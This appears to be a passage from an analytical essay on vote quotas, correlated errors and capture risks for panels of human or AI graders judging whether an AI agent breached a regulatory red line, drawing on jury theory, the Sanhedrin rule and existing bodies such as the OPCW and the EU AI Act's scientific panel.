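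Shu then replaced one grader's vote with the result of running some of each program's tests. One changed vote can reverse only a 4 to 3 result, so all the improvement came from those cases. Using the test result instead of the majority vote in those cases raised accuracy to 85.6 percent, but using the tests alone gave 87.6 percent. The comparison is biased toward the tests, because the full set they were drawn from defined the right answer. Still, when a factual question can be checked directly, such as by using server records to see whether the agent used the password, a regulator should check before counting opinions.

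Kohli's first set shows how reliability fell as the nine models divided. The table leaves out the few votes that split three ways.

| Vote | Items | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 90.9% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7% |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6% |

When any grader dissented, the panel's accuracy averaged 63.1 percent. Unanimous votes were the most reliable, but 9.1 percent of them were wrong, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if the graders' errors were independent. Here unanimous votes accounted for only about a tenth of the panel's errors, so reviewing every vote with a dissent would have caught most of the errors, but it would have meant reviewing 68 percent of the items.

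*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* measured how well the vote split ranks wrong verdicts above right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across five benchmarks, the split scored between 0.52 and 0.74, and a combined measure scored between 0.63 and 0.79. The combined measure used each AI grader's confidence, whether that confidence fitted the other graders' answers and, where the data allowed, how much the answers changed when researchers swapped the order of the options or changed the instructions. It also separated right from wrong verdicts when the same graders had voted the same way, with a score of 0.69. A regulator that uses AI graders could easily adopt the order-swapping check by running a unanimous panel again with the company's defence placed first and sending the case to an expert if the verdict changes.

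Some unanimous errors are very hard to detect from votes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds agreement between different models useful for checking answers to science problems. However, it also examined six problems on which the whole panel agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key. In two, the panel's answer was correct but written differently. In the other four, the models made the same mistake for the same reason, such as a shared convention for reporting a chemical quantity.

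Overlap also makes a panel look better than it is to anyone who judges panels by how rarely they split. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time. When the advisers were independent, at least two were on each side in 95 percent of cases. When they were strongly correlated, that fell to 63 percent, and the chance that all 14 were wrong rose from about one in 20 million to 1.5 percent.

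Better evidence can remove shared errors that can't be seen in the votes. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, had three small AI models judge factual claims with an altered number or name. When the number was wrong, all three accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent; when the name was wrong, they did so 18 times as often. Once the models could read a trusted reference, they never all accepted the same false claim. With references found by automatic search, they still accepted fewer false claims than with no reference, but they also rejected more true ones. For the seven graders, the equivalent of a trusted reference would be the supplier's outage records, or the contract that says whether the company could run such tests, but they would still have to judge for themselves whether nine hours is serious.

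### A court that acquitted when everyone convicted

In Kohli's data, a unanimous vote was weaker evidence than it looked, but still the strongest available. Under some conditions, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a vote with one dissent. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* models this, starting from a rule of the Sanhedrin, the court of 23 or 71 judges that tried capital cases under Talmudic law. If all the judges voted to convict, the defendant went free.

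The Talmud's own explanation, as translated in Sefaria's *Unanimous Juries in Louisiana*, is that the court had to wait overnight before it could convict, in case a judge thought of a reason to acquit. When every judge already favoured conviction, nobody was left to look for one. Dewan instead argues that a unanimous conviction could come from a ruler who controls the court and can make every judge convict, whereas a lone dissent is a sign that the judges were free to disagree.

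In the model, there is a probability λ that somebody has captured the whole court, in which case every judge votes to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. Otherwise the n judges vote independently and each is right with probability p. Any vote with a dissent must then come from a free court, and k votes to convict multiply the odds of guilt by (p/(1 − p)) to the power 2k − n. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. A unanimous conviction could come from either kind of court, so its ratio is

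[(1 − λ)pⁿ + λ] / [(1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ]

Suppose seven graders vote independently and are each right 80 percent of the time, unless someone has captured the panel, which has a 5 percent chance of being true. A captured panel always votes 7 to 0 for a breach. A 6 to 1 vote for a breach can therefore come only from a free panel, and it is 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely in a real breach as in a harmless case. A free panel would vote 7 to 0 for a breach in 21 percent of real breaches and 0.00128 percent of harmless cases. With the chance of capture included, that unanimous vote is only (0.95 × 0.21 + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.0000128 + 0.05), or about 5, times as likely in a real breach as in a harmless case.

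| Vote for a breach | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a breach at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 4 | 31% |
| 5 to 2 | 64 | 88% |
| 6 to 1 | 1,024 | 99% |
| 7 to 0 | 5 | 36% |

Without any risk of capture, the unanimous vote would have a ratio of 16,384. But a 7 to 0 vote becomes weaker evidence than a 6 to 1 vote once the chance of capture exceeds about 1 in 5,200, and weaker than a 5 to 2 vote above about 1 in 300.

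The rule is also meant to discourage capture of the court. If someone forces every judge to convict, the defendant is acquitted, so they must stage a dissent to get a conviction. The Sanhedrin's procedure made this difficult. Scribes wrote down the judges' reasons, so the false dissenter needed a convincing argument, and he had a night in which to change sides. Dewan proves that no other rule based on the vote count does better if staging a dissent is more trouble than the conviction is worth and convicting the innocent is a worse error than acquitting the guilty.

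The same arithmetic applies even when nobody is corrupt. *Too good to be true* (2016) considers witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the police ran the line-up badly, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time regardless of guilt. *Too good to be true* calculates that, starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 percent certain. A panel of AI graders could fail in a similar way if a software error showed all seven the wrong log.

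### Panels named by states or companies

The Sanhedrin rule would wrongly acquit far more often on a panel of seven than on a court of 23. At 80 percent accuracy, 23 independent judges would all vote to convict a guilty defendant only 0.6 percent of the time. Seven independent graders would unanimously flag 21 percent of real breaches, and the rule would clear the agent each time. Dewan answers that judges who know the rule can vote strategically, with the last one dissenting to secure the conviction. That works only if they vote in turn and in the open, so a panel that votes secretly can't rely on it.

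The model also gives every case the same difficulty. Real panels judge a mix of obvious and doubtful cases, so independent graders will be unanimous more often than the model predicts. If an agent plainly deleted a hospital's records, for example, honest graders should all say yes, and their agreement would be no reason to doubt their independence.

A captured panel may still split if the captor doesn't need every vote. If four of seven votes are enough for a finding, a state that wants one has no reason to control the other three graders, and their dissent makes the panel look independent. Dewan accepts this limit and gives the example of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal after 2015, where the governing party packed the court with a reliable majority and other judges went on dissenting. A panel captured this way could produce a 4 to 3 vote like the one in the seven graders' case. Random selection,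 fixed terms and rules that remove graders with a conflict of interest protect better against a packed majority than suspicion of consensus does.

Even a captor who wants unanimity may be able to fake a dissent with little effort. If one captured panel in five staged a 6 to 1 vote, the ratio for that vote would fall from 1,024 to about 35. The Sanhedrin's written reasons were a defence against this, and a red-line panel that publishes only its vote count would lack that defence.

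Companies would usually push in the other direction, because a developer that names the graders wants them to clear its agent. The suspicious result is then a unanimous no. With a 5 percent chance of capture towards clearance, seven noes divide the odds of a breach by about 5 instead of 16,384. They are still evidence against a breach, but much weaker, and Dewan shows that no amount of such capture turns a unanimous acquittal into a reason to convict.

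How much to trust a unanimous panel therefore depends heavily on who could have influenced all its members at once. If seven rival governments each name one grader, capturing the whole panel would take seven separate efforts, so their agreement would be strong evidence. If one company names all seven, or one supplier provides all the AI graders, a single contract or software update could sway every vote. In that case, the regulator could send a unanimous verdict to a second panel named by a different body. Under the earlier assumptions, with a separate 5 percent risk of capture for each panel, two unanimous findings of a breach would multiply its odds by about 25, while a unanimous finding followed by a 6 to 1 vote for a breach would multiply them by about 5,100.

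## How many votes a finding should need

Even a regulator that knew the exact probability of a breach would have to decide how high that probability must be to justify a finding. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false finding can strip a company of its licence over conduct that the rule allowed, and it cuts off customers who relied on the agent. A missed breach leaves a dangerous agent running and gives other developers less reason to fear the ban. Raising the quota of yes votes makes false findings rarer and missed breaches more common.

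### From costs to a number of votes

Let C_F be the cost of a false finding, C_M the cost of a missed breach and P the probability that the agent crossed the line. If the regulator makes a finding, it is wrong with probability 1 − P, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C_F. If it makes none, the expected cost is P × C_M. A finding is the cheaper choice when P × C_M is larger than (1 − P) × C_F, which rearranges to

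P > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a false finding is as bad as a missed breach, the regulator should make a finding when a breach is more likely than not. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Read literally, that makes a false finding ten times as bad as a missed breach, so the probability of a breach would have to exceed 10/11, or about 91 percent. If a missed breach is a hundred times as bad as a false finding, the threshold drops to 1/101, or about 1 percent.

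To turn the threshold into a quota, it helps to use odds. The rule above is the same as requiring the odds of a breach to exceed C_F/C_M. If n graders are independent and equally good, with sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, and the base rate is π, then k yes votes justify a finding when

π/(1 − π) × (s/f)ᵏ × ((1 − s)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > C_F/C_M

The quota is the smallest k that satisfies this.

The table shows how likely a breach is at each vote count, and how many mistakes each quota would produce in 10,000 cases, of which 500 are breaches. It again assumes seven graders with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, so changing one vote from no to yes multiplies the odds of a breach by 36 (8 × 4.5).

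| Yes votes | Chance of a breach at a 5% base rate | Chance of a breach at a 0.1% base rate | Breaches missed if this is the quota | False findings if this is the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0001% | 0 | 4,956 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.003% | 0 | 1,422 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.1% | 2 | 244 |
| 4 | 70% | 4% | 17 | 26 |
| 5 | 98.8% | 62% | 74 | 2 |
| 6 | 99.97% | 98% | 212 | 0 |
| 7 | 99.999% | 99.95% | 395 | 0 |

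If 5 percent of cases are breaches and a false finding is as bad as a missed breach, a finding should need four yes votes, since four make a breach 70 percent likely and three make it only 6 percent likely. If a false finding is ten times worse than a missed breach, a finding should need five votes, because the breach must be at least 91 percent likely. If a missed breach is a hundred times worse than a false finding, three votes are enough. When only one case in a thousand is a breach, four yes votes make a breach only 4 percent likely, so a finding should need five even if the two errors are equally bad.

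Nobody can say exactly how much worse one of these errors is than the other, but with independent graders a rough estimate is enough. At the 5 percent base rate, 4 remains the right quota unless a false finding is more than 2.4 times as bad as a missed breach, or a missed breach is more than 15 times as bad as a false finding. A quota of 5 is right when a false finding is between 2.4 and 85 times as bad as a missed breach. Requiring all seven votes makes sense only when a false finding is more than about 3,000 times as bad.

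### How overlapping errors change the quota

These numbers depend heavily on the graders making errors independently. Suppose their error rates stay the same, but nearly all of them misjudge certain logs, so their answers are correlated even among cases of the same kind. As before, the table assumes that case difficulty follows a beta distribution. A correlation of 0.1 is roughly what Kohli's figures imply for people drawn from a crowd, and 0.4 is close to the figure for the nine AI models.

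| Base rate and costs | Quota if independent | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, equal costs | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5%, false finding 10 times worse | 5 | 6 | None |
| 5%, missed breach 100 times worse | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1%, equal costs | 5 | 7 | None |

"None" means that even seven yes votes would not justify a finding. At a correlation of 0.4 between graders, a unanimous yes multiplies the odds of a breach by about 54, and a 4 to 3 vote multiplies them by only 2.6. If the graders were independent, a unanimous yes would multiply the odds by two million. With a 5 percent base rate and a correlation of 0.4, a unanimous yes makes a breach 74 percent likely, well short of the 91 percent needed for a finding.

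The same correlation lowers one of the quotas to a single vote, because six noes from graders who tend to make the same mistake are weak evidence too. One yes against six noes leaves the probability of a breach at 1.8 percent, which is above the 1 percent threshold. When votes carry little information, the decision depends mostly on the base rate and how bad each kind of error would be.

A regulator therefore can't apply a quota of five votes, calculated for independent graders, to a panel of seven similar AI models. Even a unanimous vote from such a panel may be too weak to support a severe penalty.

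### From one grader to all seven

If any one grader could trigger a finding, the panel would almost never miss a breach, but it would make a finding in 52 percent of harmless cases, which is too many for a finding to carry a penalty. A one-grader trigger is useful when a false alarm has minor consequences, such as only sending the log to a second reader. It also suits breaches that only one panel member is likely to recognise, such as damage to equipment that only that member has operated.

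Simple majority makes the fewest total mistakes at a 5 percent base rate. It also never produces a finding on a minority of the votes, as the formula sometimes would. For example, if half the cases are breaches and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, three yeses against four noes make a breach 56 percent likely, because these graders raise few false alarms. Requiring four votes in that case would raise the share of wrong decisions only from 1.5 to 1.8 percent, which seems worthwhile for a rule that people will accept.

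A supermajority of five suits a finding that carries a heavy penalty. It cuts false findings from 26 to 2 in the 10,000 cases but misses 57 more breaches. It also offers some protection against a corrupt grader who always votes yes. Such a grader would raise the false-finding rate from 0.3 to 1.6 percent if a finding needed four votes, but only to 0.1 percent if it needed five.

Raising the quota also makes it easier for a corrupt grader to block a finding. If one of the seven graders always says no, the share of breaches missed rises from 3 to 10 percent with a quota of four and from 15 to 34 percent with a quota of five. If the panel must be unanimous, that grader blocks every finding. This is a serious weakness when governments or companies name the panel's members. Separately, Dewan treats a court that always convicts unanimously as suspect.

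Requiring unanimity would miss 79 percent of breaches here even if everyone were honest. Its defenders can reply that jurors talk until they agree instead of just voting privately, and that they usually succeed. *A Profile of Hung Juries*, from the National Center for State Courts, reports that 71 percent of the felony jury trials it covered ended in conviction, 19 percent in acquittal, and only 6 percent in a hung jury. Those figures don't show how many holdouts changed their minds for good reasons and how many gave in so they could go home.

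### When graders vote with the quota in mind

The calculations so far assume that graders vote according to their own reading of the evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that jurors may vote against their own reading under a unanimity rule, even when they all want the right verdict. Requiring unanimity can therefore convict more innocent people than majority rule would.

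Suppose seven graders are each right 70 percent of the time, a breach is as likely as not, and both kinds of error are equally bad. One grader reads the log and sees no breach. If a finding must be unanimous, this grader's vote changes the result only when the other six all vote yes. If those six voted honestly, the odds of a breach are then (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, even after counting this grader's own reading. The grader is therefore probably wrong whenever the vote matters, and ought to vote yes. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen describes such a juror as "effectively delegating the group's decision" to the others.

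The others can reason in the same way, though. If they all vote yes whatever they see, their votes contain no information to defer to. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which nobody could do better by voting differently. In the equilibrium here, graders who see a breach always vote yes, and those who see none still vote yes 70 percent of the time. Six yes votes are then just weak enough as evidence of a breach that a grader who sees none does equally well by voting yes or no.

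| Seven graders, each right 70% of the time | False findings | Missed breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 13% | 13% |
| Unanimity with honest votes | 0.02% | 92% |
| Unanimity with strategic votes | 19% | 48% |

When graders vote strategically, requiring unanimity produces more false findings and more missed harms than majority rule does. Increasing the number of graders to 21 raises the false-finding rate to 22 percent under unanimity but lowers it to below 3 percent under majority rule.

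How much this should worry a red-line regulator depends on the panel. With the better graders from the main example and a 5 percent base rate, strategic voting under unanimity produces false findings in 0.2 percent of harmless cases, slightly fewer than majority rule does. But it misses 62 percent of breaches, compared with 3 percent under majority rule. For a competent panel that rarely sees a real breach, missed breaches may therefore be a stronger objection to unanimity than false findings.

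The temptation to vote dishonestly disappears if the regulator sets the quota by the formula and the graders weigh the two errors as the regulator does. With a quota of four, a grader's vote changes the result only when exactly three of the other six have said yes. In that case, the chance of a breach is 6 percent if the grader sees none and 70 percent if the grader sees one, so the honest vote is right either way.

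A grader who thinks missed breaches are a hundred times worse than false findings would vote yes even at a 6 percent chance of a breach. Kattwinkel and Winter (2024), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, consider every possible decision procedure for a committee with a known bias of this sort and find that the best one is a vote. The regulator can also reduce strategic voting by not telling AI graders how many votes a finding needs, though experts will know the quota if it is published.

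### The defence of unanimity

Coughlan (2000) replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that Feddersen and Pesendorfer had left out two features of real juries: mistrials and discussion before the vote. When acquittal also requires unanimity, a lone dissenter sends the case to another jury instead of freeing the defendant, so a juror with doubts has less reason to suppress them. Discussion lets jurors share what they noticed before they vote. Coughlan showed that with either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then avoids errors better than any other rule.

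The mistrial argument can fail if jurors at a retrial know that earlier juries couldn't agree, according to *A theory of hung juries and informative voting* (Kojima and Takagi, 2010). Under any voting rule, honest voting is then an equilibrium only if jurors are equally likely to receive the right signal whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The seven graders don't meet that condition, since they are right about 80 percent of breaches and 90 percent of harmless cases. A regulator who sends a deadlocked case to a second panel should try to keep that panel from learning of the deadlock, which will be difficult once the case is in the news.

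In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey put people in groups of three or six and gave them private clues about which of two states was true. The groups decided by majority or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to their prediction, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

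For groups that didn't talk, the researchers could explain both results with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, a single stray no vote prevents a conviction, so even small departures from the predicted behaviour matter a lot. In the example with graders who are right 70 percent of the time, suppose those who see no breach vote yes 50 percent of the time instead of 70 percent of the time. The false-finding rate drops from 19 to 5 percent, but the rate of missed breaches rises from 48 to 68 percent.

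*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2026) gives a more general answer. In its model, jurors have evidence of varying strength rather than just leaning one way or the other. Suppose we rank seven graders from the strongest evidence of a breach to the weakest. If a finding needs four votes, the result depends on the fourth grader, but if it must be unanimous, the result depends on the last, who has the most reason to doubt.

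Di Tillio and colleagues prove that very large juries almost always reach the right verdict if the numbers of votes needed to convict and to acquit both grow with the jury, provided that innocence and guilt produce different patterns of evidence. Large juries that must be unanimous to convict are this reliable only if a juror can sometimes find arbitrarily strong evidence of innocence, while those in which a fixed number of jurors can convict need the same to be true of evidence of guilt.

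This suggests that a lone dissenter on the red-line panel should have a veto when that grader has found evidence that could outweigh the other six opinions, such as a contract in which the supplier agreed to the test. There is little reason for a veto if the dissenter merely finds nine hours of downtime less serious than the others do. A panel of seven is small, so the theorem is only a guide here. The regulator can also get most of the benefit of a unanimity rule by letting any grader who finds apparently decisive evidence send the case back for another look.

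The same work also shows that when evidence is normally distributed, adding a grader improves the panel's decisions whether or not the quota also rises by one. But if the panel's size is fixed, changing the quota by one vote seldom gives better information for every purpose, so the choice depends on how the regulator weighs the errors. Di Tillio and colleagues add that the bad outcome for unanimity depends on unstable equilibria, which small changes in how jurors vote could upset. The strategic argument against unanimity is therefore weaker in practice than it first appeared, but the objection that unanimity misses too many breaches remains.

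### A verdict of "not established"

A 4 to 3 vote that makes a breach 70 percent likely is poor support for either answer, so the regulator might want a third verdict. To extend the cost rule to include one, let D be the cost of leaving the case open, including delay and further inquiry. The regulator should make a finding if P is above 1 − D/C_F, clear the agent if P is below D/C_M, and otherwise declare the breach "not established".

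If both errors are equally bad and leaving a case open is a tenth as bad, the thresholds are 90 percent for a finding and 10 percent for clearing the agent. At a 5 percent base rate, the seven graders would then clear the agent on three or fewer yes votes, leave the case open on four, and make a finding on five or more. If leaving a case open is more than half as bad as an error, it is never the best choice.

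A third verdict also needs its own consequences. Scotland's old verdict of "not proven" had the same legal effect as "not guilty", and a third verdict on a red line could likewise end up having the same effect as a finding that the line wasn't crossed. The regulator should say what evidence is missing, who will look for it and by when. If the deadline passes without that evidence, the regulator has to apply a default verdict.

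Each grader could also be offered the third verdict, but AI graders seem to underuse it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had AI models judge whether a set of evidence supported a factual claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On the 150 claims that the dataset labeled "conflicting", a panel of three models voting by majority chose one side 18.7 percent of the time, and four newer models judging alone did so 21.3 to 48.0 percent of the time.

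This happened despite detailed instructions on when to answer "conflicting", which gave three examples and forbade the models to reduce such a case to one side. One claim the panel judged was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about long use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, so a rule that sends only uncertain answers for review would have missed it.

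The models overcommitted about as often when the evidence was insufficient. When Xu asked them in a new session whether the evidence was materially two-sided, two models did recognise the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side. The models may overcommit because training rewards a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty, but Xu did not test this. The rates also depend on the dataset's labels for conflicting evidence, and Xu never finished having people check those labels independently.

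Asking the models about each side of the evidence separately helped somewhat, but part of the gain came from the models calling some one-sided evidence conflicting. It is safer to derive the third verdict from the vote count. Each grader answers yes or no, and the panel's verdict is "not established" when the number of yeses falls between two published numbers. Graders who think the log lacks a crucial fact can record this separately. The regulator should pay attention to these notes, because more evidence can fill a gap in the log but won't settle a conflict between complete records.

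### A low quota to pause, a higher one to declare

The regulator has more than one decision to make, and mistakes have different consequences for each. Pausing a harmless agent for two weeks costs its company some revenue, while leaving a dangerous agent running could do far more harm. If leaving it running is a hundred times worse, the regulator should pause an agent whenever a breach is more than 1 percent likely. At a 5 percent base rate, that takes three yes votes. A public finding with a heavy fine might need five. In the running example, a 4 to 3 vote would then pause the agent without declaring a breach.

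The two-stage rule also reduces errors if the second stage uses a fresh panel. Suppose two yes votes from the first panel are enough to pause an agent and pass its log to seven new graders. In the 10,000 cases, nearly all 500 breaches go forward, along with 1,422 harmless cases. Breaches therefore make up 26 percent of the logs that reach the second panel, compared with 5 percent of all cases. A yes vote from the second panel is then more likely to be correct, so four votes are enough where a single panel would need five, even if a false finding is ten times worse than a missed breach.

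The two panels together miss 17 breaches and make 4 false findings, while a single panel with a quota of five misses 74 and makes 2. If each false finding counts as ten missed breaches, using two panels lowers the weighted total of errors from 91 to 56. However, the second panel has to review 1,922 logs, and the two-stage rule causes needless pauses. The rule is still better overall as long as each needless pause is less than about a fortieth as bad as a missed breach.

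These gains depend on the second panel's errors being independent of the first's, so the second panel needs different graders who don't know how the first panel voted.

A pause can also become a punishment, since a year-long investigation may hurt a small company more than a fine would. The regulator will feel little pressure to finish if the agent is already switched off, so a pause should end automatically after a fixed period unless the panel votes to extend it. A low quota can also be abused, because two graders with a grudge could keep opening cases against the same company. The regulator can limit this by requiring written reasons and new evidence for each repeat case.

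### What existing bodies require

US criminal courts set the highest possible threshold for conviction, a unanimous jury. In *Ramos v. Louisiana*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires unanimity for serious offences in state as well as federal courts (SCOTUSblog, *Ramos v. Louisiana*, 2020). The ruling mattered mainly for Louisiana and Oregon (Equal Justice Initiative, *Supreme Court Holds Jury Verdicts Must Be Unanimous in Criminal Cases*, 2020), which had both allowed convictions on the votes of 10 out of 12 jurors. Evangelisto Ramos was serving life without parole although two jurors had voted to acquit him.

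The Court decided *Ramos* by 6 votes to 3, and it did not reach the unanimity rule by weighing errors. It declined to reassess whether the right is important enough to keep, or to "balance it away aided by no more than social statistics", according to the opinion as quoted in Attorney at Law Magazine's *SCOTUS Rules Unanimity an ‘Important Enough’ Right*. *Ramos* is therefore poor evidence that unanimity is the best quota for a new kind of panel.

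A hung jury also produces something like a "not established" verdict, since prosecutors may retry the defendant. A FindLaw column apparently written before *Ramos* objects that this is unfair to a defendant whom eleven of twelve jurors would acquit. It recommends requiring a supermajority to convict and a simple majority to acquit, and predicts that this would effectively abolish hung juries. Some could remain, because if conviction took nine votes and acquittal seven, a jury split 7 to 5 for conviction would meet neither requirement.

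Investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can name those responsible for a chemical attack in Syria if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" it, and member states vote only on how to respond. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 41-member Executive Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes.

In 2020 the investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. The Council then set Syria a deadline to declare its weapons, and in 2021 the full conference of member states suspended Syria's voting rights. If too few states had supported these measures, Syria would have escaped the penalty, but the investigators' finding would still have stood. Under a red-line treaty, a panel of experts could likewise decide whether an agent crossed the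 line, and governments could decide only on the response.

The Convention also lets a single member state demand an inspection on another's territory. Under Article IX, the Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. Yet no state made such a demand in the Convention's first 25 years, so a low quota doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Governments may fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of an inspection that finds nothing.

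The European Union requires much more agreement to raise an alarm about AI. A scientific panel can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model, but the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires support from at least a simple majority of the panel's members. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts to the panel in June. An expert who spots a danger must therefore persuade 30 colleagues, and those who don't respond count against the alert.

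The regulation's preamble, reproduced by Europalov, justifies the majority requirement by the alert's "relevance and possible implications" for the provider. That concern is reasonable if an alert damages a company's reputation. But an alert only prompts the AI Office to look, so the requirement applies a threshold suited to a finding to an early warning. The panel may adopt more specific procedures, and could, for example, let a few members start a confidential inquiry and keep the majority vote for the formal alert.

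### What proposed AI bodies would require

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* comes closest to the panel of seven. It proposes a review body of seven senior staff inside an AI company, who would check government contracts against two standards, one requiring human control over each use of force and the other banning untargeted profiling of people. The author, who recently left Google DeepMind, wrote it with that company's constraints in mind.

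The quotas rise with the seriousness of the step:

- One member from the AI research side can decide that a new contract needs review before signature.
- Any two members can open a review of an active contract.
- A majority can maintain a finding of non-compliance after the company's leaders have explained why they want to proceed anyway.
- Six of the seven can send the dispute to a committee of the company's board, or five if it concerns the use of force.

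Requiring fewer votes for force fits the cost rule, since a missed breach there could kill people. The framework also requires less evidence to suspend a customer than to terminate the contract. The company must be able to suspend a customer within 72 hours of having a "reasonable basis to believe" that a violation has occurred, and it may terminate the contract once the body has confirmed the violation. Reviews before signature last ten business days and can be extended once by ten more. If the body issues no finding or hold in that time, the contract can go ahead.

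Two details of the framework need fixing. Members from the company's public-sector teams must step aside when their own team negotiated the contract. If both of them step aside, only five of the seven members remain, so a finding on profiling cannot get the six votes it needs to reach the board. The framework also lets four members conduct a review, but does not specify whether a "majority" then means three of those four or four of the seven.

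The body can't block a contract, however many members agree. Its main source of leverage is an annual report, where staff can see how often leaders overrode the body. The author thought the right to go to the board could be given up in negotiation, so the quotas of five and six may be the first part to be dropped.

Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, propose a different institution, an internal court that would interpret the vague principles guiding a developer's models. Users could flag a model's response with a button, software would sort the complaints, and a court of five to seven full-time staff would choose which cases to hear. The court would publish its reasoning, which would serve as precedent and as training material for later models.

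One explanation for the failings of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, is that its rulings were too narrow. It decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, and each decision applied only to near-identical posts. A court whose rulings shape every later model has a larger effect, but its mistakes are also more harmful. The cost rule therefore calls for more caution about an error that training will repeat in millions of conversations than about one that affects a single post.

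Darmon and Reed want the court to be large enough for its members to disagree, but they don't say how many votes it should take to hear a case or to decide one. At the US Supreme Court, whose selection of cases they compare with their own scheme, it takes four of the nine justices to hear a case and five to decide it. An AI company could set similar thresholds before its court hears its first case.
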